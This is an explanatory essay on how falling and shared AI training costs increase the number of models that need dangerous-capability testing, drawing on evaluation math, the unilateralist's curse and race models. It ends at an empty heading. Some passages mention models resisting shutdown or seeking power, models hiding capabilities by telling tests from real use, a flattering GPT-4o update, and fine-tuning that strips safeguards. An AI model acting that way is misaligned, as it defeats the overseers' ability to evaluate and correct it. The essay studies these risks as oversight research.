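# Cheaper and Shared AI Training and the Number of Hazardous Models

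## The claim about cost sharing and the terms it uses

Few organisations can afford to build a leading general-purpose AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. More developers can build capable models if the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, or if several parties share it. More models then need to be checked for dangerous abilities before release.

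Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argued that splitting the cost may make AI harder to oversee. If enough people who could not pay for a capable model individually pool their computers, they may command more computing power than the largest AI company. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between the computing power used to train a model and its performance, suggest that the result could then be about as capable as the best models. The members of a group could also each train a specialist, one in programming and another in biology, and combine the specialists into a single model that is good at both, although Chan and colleagues call combination on that scale highly speculative. Some of the resulting models will be so general, or will have taken so much computing power, that somebody ought to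 test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or behave in ways its developers did not intend.

Chan and colleagues write that hazard would not increase if testers could reliably find every dangerous or misaligned model before release. But test methods were unreliable in 2023, and even a mandatory scheme for all models would not have guaranteed that testers caught every significant risk. Testing also takes a lot of time and money, since the tester may have to hire specialists in many fields to probe one model over a long period. It is hard to require such testing from a loose collective whose members may be anonymous. A dedicated organisation could do it for them, but it might not keep up with new models, depending on how capable or large a model has to be before it needs a test. Automated testing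 could reduce the work, but it was still preliminary in 2023.

Chan and colleagues do not say that shared training will produce models significantly better than the best existing ones. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give reason to doubt that it will. They expect the large cloud companies to keep their lead, because those companies can quickly adopt any improvement that volunteers come up with. Chan and colleagues' argument still holds in that case, because a model can trail the leaders and still be capable enough to need testing. The argument also does not depend on malicious builders. Chan and colleagues expect people to build such models for legitimate reasons, such as customising a model for their own purposes or making one freely available, and they mention volunteer groups that could adapt a model to a minority language. Harm would come later,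 when somebody else misuses the model or when it turns out to be misaligned.

One might object that large companies benefit from the same techniques, so that outsiders gain no ground. Chan and colleagues reply that such companies have plenty of money but a limited number of people. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the time they cite, and however cheap training became, a staff of that size could pursue only a handful of projects in parallel. The open-source community has far more hands, and most of the growth in the number of models would come from there. (The big laboratories have grown since, which weakens the reply somewhat without removing it.)

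The 2023 paper is about fine-tuning, or adapting, existing models that anyone can download. Its reasoning also applies when a group pools enough computers to train a model from scratch, because an evaluator faces the same queue of untested models either way. Chan and colleagues extend many of their points to companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy, though such a company can filter the customers' data and monitor what they do.

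### Training, releasing and testing a model

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which the developer or anyone else with access can use to make other models.

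Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. It also needs compute (computing power), data and expertise, but Chan and colleagues describe the amounts as orders of magnitude lower. Low-Rank Adaptation, a widely used method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of parameters to train by a factor of about ten thousand with no apparent loss of performance. In distillation, a related technique, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Derived models are models made from existing ones by fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

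Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so some rules set a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, above which a model receives extra scrutiny. Compute is a rough proxy for ability, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

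After training a model, many companies keep its weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes oversight difficult. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and they can fine-tune away the safeguards inside it. Nobody can monitor all the copies. A model may also pass between many people in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a fault.

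Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers find a problem after an open-weight model is released, it is too late to withdraw the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best models.

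The tests are called evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), on which Chan and colleagues rely, divides them into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do in areas that include hacking, deception, manipulation, weapons acquisition and copying itself to other computers. An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down or seeks power. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. Open-weight models require more testing, because a worst-case assessment must also cover versions that have been maliciously fine-tuned.

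Shevlane and colleagues' scheme assumes a developer with staff and authority. The developer tests the model internally, gives outside researchers and auditors access, and can delay a training run or withhold a release if the results are bad. Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for the internal testing. A collective of volunteers may have nobody to do these things. Chan and colleagues present this as a problem of cost, but the lack of anyone with the authority to halt training or a release seems at least as serious, because outside funding would not fix it.

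How much hazard gets past oversight depends on three quantities:

- coverage, the share of new models that somebody evaluates before release;
- the detection rate, the probability that an evaluation finds a hazard that is present;
- the response rate, the probability that the developer fixes a detected hazard or withholds the model.

If coverage, the detection rate and the response rate were all 100%, no hazardous model would leave the queue, however many entered it. Expense and anonymity reduce coverage. Weak methods lower the detection rate, and they have persisted since 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities from testers. The 2023 argument hardly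 covers the response rate and rests on the assumption that finding a problem is enough.

### Hazard and risk

Chan and colleagues make a claim about hazard and leave risk for later work. They take the distinction from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, who break down the risk from a given hazard as follows:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard means the severity and prevalence of sources of harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with those sources, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to damage. The equation is notional, and the multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate it with leaks from a chemical plant. The owner can use less dangerous chemicals, which reduces the hazard, build far from any town, which reduces exposure, or give the workers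 protective clothing, which reduces vulnerability. (Bengio and colleagues use the words differently. For them a hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.)

Because hazard and risk differ, a count of hazardous AI models can't by itself establish how much risk they pose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. These models add to hazard as defined above, but whether they add much to risk depends on who uses them, for what, and how well the targets can defend themselves. Cheaper training also helps defenders, so risk can fall even as hazard rises. Chan and colleagues concede that better automated searches for software flaws might reduce the total damage even if attacks became more frequent.

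The word "prevalence" poses a further difficulty. A hundred models with the same dangerous capability create more hazard than one, even if the other ninety-nine don't enable anyone to do anything new. Many researchers prefer to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and Kryś and colleagues recommend that test for decentralised training. A model that merely duplicates a freely available one would add almost no marginal risk. The 2023 argument is strongest where the additional models differ from earlier ones or reach people the earlier ones did not.

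### Cost reduction and cost sharing

Cost reduction is a fall in the total cost of training a model to a given level of ability. Cost sharing splits the cost of training among several parties, so that each pays less even if the total rises. Chan and colleagues calculate that the cost of training a $100 million model would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000 if it halved every nine months, the pace at which compute requirements had been falling in computer vision. If 100,000 people split the original cost, they could train the model immediately for $1,000 each. If pooling were so inefficient that it doubled the total, they would pay $2,000 each.

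Dividing training among scattered machines is inefficient. Chan and colleagues cite a method for doing so by Binhang Yuan and colleagues, with which training took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a modern data centre. This was a good result, given that the network between the machines was 100 times slower.

Cost reduction and cost sharing pose different problems for an overseer. When a better algorithm cuts the cost, training takes fewer FLOP, so an equally capable model may fall below a compute threshold, though there is still a single developer to question. Cost sharing leaves the compute as high as before or higher, so the model still crosses the threshold, but it is no longer obvious who should have it tested. Chan and colleagues argue that cost reduction could help small groups misuse AI, for example in chemical attacks, while cost sharing strains oversight. But cost reduction also strains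 oversight, because each developer who can newly afford to train a capable model may add another for overseers to check.

Cost sharing takes several forms. In decentralised training, many parties use their own computers to train one model together over the internet. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a training run that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, and that would have taken a standard eight-chip machine over three months. Groups can also combine separately trained models. For example, if one group has fine-tuned a model for a language and another has fine-tuned one for a task, the merged model can perform the task in that language. When developers build on a common base model, one of them pays for pretraining and the rest pay only for their own fine-tuning. With publicly funded compute, taxpayers pay for the machines on which universities or small firms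 train their models. Chan and colleagues discuss decentralised training and model combination under the heading of cost sharing, and building on a common base and using publicly funded compute also fit their definition.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed" for a training run that one central entity coordinates across several distant sites, and "decentralised" for training on computers contributed by a community, with no central coordinator.

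Companies adopt distributed training mainly because of electricity. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Forecasters expect such runs to need several gigawatts by 2030, which a single site can rarely supply. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres for this reason or a similar one, whereas xAI trained Grok 3 in one place. Neither is a case of cost sharing, because one company organised each run and is responsible for the model. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1 as their example of decentralised training. The start-up Prime Intellect trained this model, which has about 10 billion parameters, with many contributors on different continents. Distributed and decentralised training use the same algorithms, which let distant machines exchange updates much less often.

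INTELLECT-1 does not quite fit the definition. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training system had become fully decentralised by 2025. A run may still depend on one server that merges everybody's updates, or on an organisation that assigns the work and manages the machines. It is more practical to call training decentralised when many parties own the computers and the internet links them, with or without a coordinator. The coordinator still matters a great deal for oversight, because a regulator can ask Prime Intellect for test results but would have nobody to ask in a network of equals that anyone may join without approval, which is the goal of several of these projects.

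## When more models mean more hazard, in theory

### Counting the models that get through

Chan and colleagues argue that more models bring no more hazard if testers catch every dangerous one. The simple formula below shows how good the testing would have to be. It is an illustration and does not come from any published work.

Suppose that developers release N models a year that are capable enough to need testing, and that a share p of them is hazardous because of a dangerous capability or misalignment. Write c for coverage, s for the detection rate and r for the response rate. Oversight stops a hazardous model only if somebody tests it, the test finds the hazard and the developer acts on the finding, which happens with probability c × s × r. The expected number of hazardous models that get through each year is therefore

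H = N p (1 − c s r)

The part in brackets is the miss rate. H stays at zero as N grows only if c, s and r all equal 1. If any of them is below 1 and all three stay constant, H grows in proportion to N. If N grows g-fold, the miss rate must fall g-fold to keep H unchanged.

The numbers in the following table are invented. In every row, one model in ten is hazardous (p = 0.1).

| Case | Models a year (N) | Coverage (c) | Detection rate (s) | Response rate (r) | Hazardous models that get through (H) |
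|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 0.70 |
| More models, same rates | 100 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 3.5 |
| More models, still only 18 evaluations | 100 | 18% | 80% | 90% | 8.7 |
| More models, perfect coverage and response | 100 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 2.0 |

When evaluators can test only 18 models a year, they stop about 1.3 hazardous ones on average, whether developers release 20 models or 100, so any additional hazardous models get through. This assumes that evaluators pick models at random. If they could choose well enough in advance that all ten hazardous models were among the 18 tested, only 2.8 would get through on average. A compute threshold is one way to try to choose which models to test, and its value depends on how well compute predicts hazard.

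In the last row, detection is the limit. Testers examine every model and developers act on every finding, but a fifth of the hazardous models still pass. Perfect coverage and response would hold H at its original 0.70 only until N reached about 35. To hold it there with 100 models, the miss rate would have to fall from 35% to 7%, which requires coverage, detection and response of about 97.6% each. More money can pay for more testers, and a law can compel developers to respond, but neither helps if nobody knows how to find the hazard. (What the real rates are is a matter for the records of testing.)

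The formula treats p as fixed, but p would probably change as N grows. Many of the additional models would be harmless, such as those that volunteers adapt to a minority language, and small groups often train weaker models than large companies do. Both facts lower p. But if the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling, more new developers will reach the level at which dangerous capabilities appear. New developers may also have fewer people working on safety, and competition may lead every developer to take less care.

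A lower p among the additional models would not necessarily make up for their number. If only 2% of the 80 additional models are hazardous but nobody tests them, they add 1.6 hazardous models a year, more than twice as many as get through testing from the original 20.

### Models that fail together

H is an average, and for some harms a single failure is enough. The probability that a given model is hazardous and gets through is q = p(1 − c s r), or 3.5% at the starting point in the table. If models fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one hazardous model gets through in a year is

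1 − (1 − q)^N

This comes to 51% with 20 models and 97% with 100. Even with perfect coverage and response, it's 87% for 100 models because detection is imperfect.

Independence is a strong assumption when many developers start from the same base model and evaluators use the same tests. At the opposite extreme, either every model is hazardous and gets through, or none does. The chance of at least one failure is then 3.5% regardless of N. The average H is the same as before, but most years have no failures, and in a rare year all 100 models fail at once.

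Reality presumably lies between these extremes. Suppose the 100 models belong to five families of twenty, each built on its own base, and every model in a family is hazardous if its base is. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − q)^5, or 16%, and each failure produces twenty hazardous models. That chance depends more on the number of bases than on the number of models. Evaluators with little capacity would do well to test the bases thoroughly, since a hazard they find there applies to the whole family. But if a test can't detect a hazard, repeating it on all twenty models won't help. Experiments are needed to measure how much derived models inherit from a base.

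The chance of at least one failure is the better measure when later models merely duplicate the first, and H is better when they differ from it or reach other people.

### The unilateralist's curse

A hazardous model may also reach the public because one of many well-meaning developers misjudges it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes situations in which any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everybody. Even if all of them care only about the common good, whether the action happens depends on the judgment of the most optimistic member. Australia had virtually no wild rabbits before 1859, though many people could have introduced them. That year Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, believing they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Releasing a model's weights is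 similar, because a single developer can do it and the release is irreversible.

In the mathematical model, N agents consider a step whose true value is V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each agent estimates this value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent, and on average they are neither optimistic nor pessimistic. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, an agent refrains from a harmful step with probability F(−V*). The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

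P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and consider a step with V* = −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error. One agent acting alone would take this step 16% of the time. The probability that at least one agent takes it rises to about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. For a much more harmful step, with V* = −3, the same formula gives less than 3% for twenty agents but 74% for a thousand. If thousands of people can release a model, one person with a very unusual opinion is enough for it to be released.

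As a remedy, the agents can share their information, vote, or defer to existing laws and customs. They can also correct for their own optimism. If you are about to do something that everybody else in your position has declined to do, that is evidence that you have overestimated its value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution is best when true values, too, are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if its estimate is above 1.

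These remedies suit a few known companies better than many developers, who can hardly hold a vote if they don't know of one another. National laws may only move the problem from developers to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the one most likely to allow it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, objects that people often mistake the curse for a flaw of collective action that affects all agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents would avoid it even without communicating, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation this requires. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes a different objection, based on history. Galileo defied the institutions of his time, and much of what people now regard as progress began in a similar way. Bostrom and colleagues call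 this embarrassing for their argument. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have deferred to authority so much that some extra boldness did good. It's also possible that humanity in effect made one long bet on science and was lucky, in which case the many individual successes are weak evidence about the next bet.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics and asks when it matters in practice. A researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because later stages of drug development are designed to catch such problems. In the notation above, c s r is high, and a society can tolerate many optimists. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas and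 with new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories. On this view, having more developers increases the danger to the extent that later checks are missing, which is close to what Chan and colleagues claim.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* also applies the curse to AI, where the least cautious developer could determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Several belonged to organisations that dismissed safety concerns. Bostrom and colleagues' result does not depend on such carelessness, so reckless developers would make matters worse than their formula suggests.

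### Races between developers

The curse concerns the decision to release a model, but competition could also make the models themselves more hazardous and so raise p. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its ability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium,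 in which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

The result depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, the risk of disaster is

1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is smaller than en, and zero otherwise. A team that cuts its precautions slightly gains some chance of beating the others, and this gain does not depend directly on how many there are. The price is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams it would have won one time in n, so the price falls as teams join. At µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

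If every team knows the others' ability, the most able team always wins and needs only enough speed to keep the runner-up from competing. Its level of precaution is the gap in ability between the two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The gap tends to be smaller when there are more teams. At the same values of µ and e, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

When each team knows only its own ability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only low-ability teams take risks and they are less likely to win against more competitors. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, where ability counts for much more than skipping precautions, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. At µ = 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. The number of teams therefore matters most when a developer can gain a large advantage by skipping precautions.

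*To regulate or not (2019)* reaches a similar conclusion with a different theoretical model, in which teams adopt safe or unsafe strategies. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then beats the safe ones. In a long race, unsafe teams become rare if either the chance of exposure or the chance of disaster is high enough. A high detection rate would then stop individual models and also reduce p, by deterring developers from building unsafe ones.

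*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger fraction on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, with a higher risk of catastrophe once it arrives. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, that a firm that stays out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

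The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues helps separate two effects of cheaper training. Cheaper training lets more firms enter, and it lets each firm do more with the same budget, which is much like having more resources. In their model, greater resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also reduce the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can use them to improve safety as well as speed, but they increase the risk when it is above. A fall in costs might therefore be harmless, or even helpful, as long as it doesn't attract many new competitors.

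All these race models concern developers who might win. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, expect cost sharing to produce AI models that are capable but not far ahead of the best. When the teams know one another's abilities, a developer in tenth place does not affect the leader's precautions. Shared training would worsen this kind of race only if it put a new competitor close behind the leader.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the same limitation explicit. In its model, two firms develop a technology, and the risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. A rival close behind adds no risk directly, though it affects when the leader stops. Each firm gains profit by advancing, but a disaster would end all profits for both. If the firms can see at once when a rival stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from a little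 more development no longer exceeds the added risk, because each knows that when it stops there, the other will too.

Firms in such a race still go further than a lone firm would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses illustrative parameters, a firm whose rival never gets started would stop after about 1.9 units of development time, while two active rivals could continue to about 3.5. Their argument for the upper limit extends to any number of firms, if all of them can observe one another perfectly.

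Cooperation may fail without that observation. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They also race forever in every equilibrium if each has too little trust that the other is rational and would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks made in January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hassabis thought he would advocate a pause if all competitors also paused, and Amodei agreed but said such an agreement would be hard to enforce. An anonymous collective would be even harder to observe or trust than a company. If it came close enough to the frontier, it could disrupt a truce among the leading companies even if it had no wish to race them.

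Fudenberg and Koh find that visibility helps, while Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but they consider different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how able their rivals are, so a leader knows how little precaution it can get away with. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn that a rival has stopped, which makes it worthwhile for them to stop too. Even this can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. An overseer who publishes test results might therefore do more good by confirming that developers have kept to a pause than by ranking their abilities.

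Followers also matter in *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, which examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In one pattern of behaviour, the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If cheaper training helped the follower catch up sooner, the leader would pause for less time.

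The evidence for these mechanisms is weaker than the mathematics. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report (2025)* noted that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market, and inferred the danger from economic principles and studies of other industries. It also mentioned an opposing incentive, since a company that releases a risky model may lose its users' trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Several leading developers have still adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

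### Developers as a check on one another

Chan and colleagues also see benefits in having more developers. If only large companies and rich states can adapt the most capable models, they can use those models to control what information people receive and to shape public opinion. Wider access would let civil society build its own models, for instance to check claims in the media. It also helps independent researchers find faults that a developer has missed. Chan and colleagues give the example of the "reversal curse", where a language model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Researchers needed to fine-tune models to investigate it.

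A world with few developers would have other weaknesses. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes concerns that important sectors could come to depend on a handful of AI companies, so that one company's failure affects them all. Suppose each developer's model independently has a 10% chance of a serious fault. With three developers, the chance that at least one model is faulty rises to 27%, so adding developers increases the risk if one faulty model is enough to cause the harm. But the chance that all three are faulty is only 0.1%, so adding developers reduces the risk if one sound model is enough to prevent the harm.

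Which case applies depends on whether defenders can contain a bad model. A sound model can help people check false claims or find and repair software flaws before attackers use them, but it's less obvious how it would stop someone who has already learned to make a chemical weapon. Most of the benefit of independence also comes from the first few developers. The chance that every model is faulty is 10% with one developer, 1% with two and practically zero with five, while the expected number of faulty models grows with each developer added. Preventing a single point of failure is therefore an argument for several independent developers but hardly for hundreds, especially if they all build on the same base and share its faults.

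The argument from concentrated power can support much larger numbers, because its aim is to let many kinds of people use and adapt AI on their own terms. An agreement among existing developers on what others may release would not achieve that aim. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar problem using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret US government documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, and the public that wanted to know would have had no vote. They also point out that helping powerful groups coordinate can harm society, as with a cartel of mafia bosses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who fear that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

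Race models leave most of this out. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the outcome still counts as a success if the winner builds a safe AI and uses it to dominate everybody else. Fear of this outcome enters the model only through the enmity e, and a higher e makes the race more dangerous. Limiting what a winner could do with its power would therefore make a victory less harmful and give rivals less reason to cut corners on safety.

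### One joint project

Cost sharing can also reduce the number of developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to do this. Several states or companies could pay for one large AI project together instead of each building their own. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly. In the bookkeeping above, N would fall at the frontier, and the project could spend some of the savings on better tests.

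Not every project of this name would have that effect. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that such a project could replace existing companies' AI development or operate alongside it, and that different designs may lead to very different outcomes. A reply quoted in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which its author wrote with the help of an AI model, cites a Simon Institute catalogue of 14 proposals and three existing projects under the label. These include a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories and an international institute that tests models. An institute that only tests models would raise c and s without changing N.

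The European version would probably add a frontier developer. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed in July 2024 to pool Europe's resources in an AI research council, as The Next Web (2024) reported. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that no single European government or company can afford to compete in large general-purpose models. If sharing costs makes it possible to build a model that nobody would otherwise have built, it raises N, as Chan and colleagues fear. An additional project may still be worthwhile if it is unusually careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public competitor can improve outcomes in some circumstances, partly because private rivals become more cautious in response.

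A joint project reduces the number of frontier developers only if it replaces the other developers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* therefore recommends a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. MacAskill (2026), who wrote the proposal, describes it as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions. Forethought expects this to make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic.

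*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that CERN may be a misleading comparison for a joint AI project, because CERN does science and people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. A joint AI project would have valuable products to sell and profits to divide among its members, so it would need rules that a physics laboratory doesn't need.

The monopoly itself is open to objections. If it works, the world depends on one organisation's judgement, and no independent competitor can expose faults that its testers miss. Other countries' limited role also weakens the protection against concentrated power, since the country that most needs checking makes the daily decisions. If a major state refuses to join and builds its own AI, the monopoly fails and the race continues with fewer but larger teams. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the unilateralist's curse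 applies in reverse when an undertaking needs everybody's consent, because the most pessimistic member can then block it.

Cooperation can also bring dangerous abilities sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race (2026)* considers laboratories that share computing power and data through an intermediary. Because sharing speeds up their progress, the intermediary would charge them a fee large enough to cover the additional risk of catastrophe. If a merger halves the number of developers but brings a hazardous model several years earlier, there is less time to improve the tests.

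Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence is a threat wherever anyone develops it, and that governments should prohibit it worldwide. By this reasoning, even a single joint project with no rivals would be unacceptable if its goal were superintelligence.

A monopoly at the frontier would also leave most other developers in place. Suppose five of the 100 models in the earlier example come from frontier developers, who then merge and release only one. At the same rates, H falls from 3.5 to 3.4. H would fall much further if frontier models were far more dangerous than the rest, but the other 95 would still need testing. If the joint project released its model's weights, those models' developers would all have a more capable base to build on.

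## Measurements of what a given ability costs to train

How quickly new developers can enter the field depends on how quickly the cost of a given ability falls. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a simple model of who gains when training gets cheaper. In the model everybody gains, with small developers reaching old abilities while large ones move on to new ones.

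### Who reaches an ability first

A developer in this model invests i dollars in computing and obtains an AI model with performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware price performance, f_h, converts dollars into FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts FLOP into performance if the developer has enough data. Both improve over time. The computing speed that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for the ImageNet result every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

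These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance each year, which helps the largest investors as much as anyone. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the company has X, the large investor may already have a more dangerous capability, Y. If a dangerous capability requires high performance, it should therefore appear first in the largest investors' models and later in those of other developers.

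A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how long a smaller developer has to wait. Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of g every year, and that the leader used R times as much compute as a follower can afford. The follower then matches the leader's achievement after

ln R / ln g years

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits 4.2 years if g is 3, two years if g is 10 and 1.1 years if g is 60. The wait gets longer if the leader keeps buying more compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute stays the same, R also grows fivefold a year. At g = 10, the wait for each year's new abilities is then 0.7 years longer than the wait for the previous year's.

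This order helps oversight because evaluators can start with models from a few large companies and learn what to look for in the many models that follow. But Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a dangerous capability until the model is in wide use, in which case much of the advance warning is lost.

### Exceptions to the order

The basic model assumes that every developer's investment stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens when these assumptions fail.

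AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from the largest investors. The leading companies also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some companies design their own chips, which may give them cheaper compute than anyone else can buy. All of this prolongs the leaders' advantage.

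A follower can get an ability sooner by using someone else's model, and its wait then doesn't depend on the cost of training. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone could have that model's abilities without paying to train it. A state, a competitor or a terrorist group that stole a model's weights would gain the same advantage.

Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large investment. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A similarly small biological model might help somebody design a pathogen, so training compute is a poor guide to hazard in this field. The developer of such a model might also not be one of the companies that overseers watch.

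Performance can also reach a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so large investors now gain almost nothing by improving them, and everybody else can catch up. If a dangerous ability has such a ceiling, the leaders lose their advantage in quality, though they could still run more copies of their models for defence.

Leading developers who put safety before speed would let others narrow the gap. If a leader finds that a misaligned model is uncontrollable and withholds it, falling costs still let more developers train the same model every year, and one of them may judge it safe, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

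### Estimates of the annual gain

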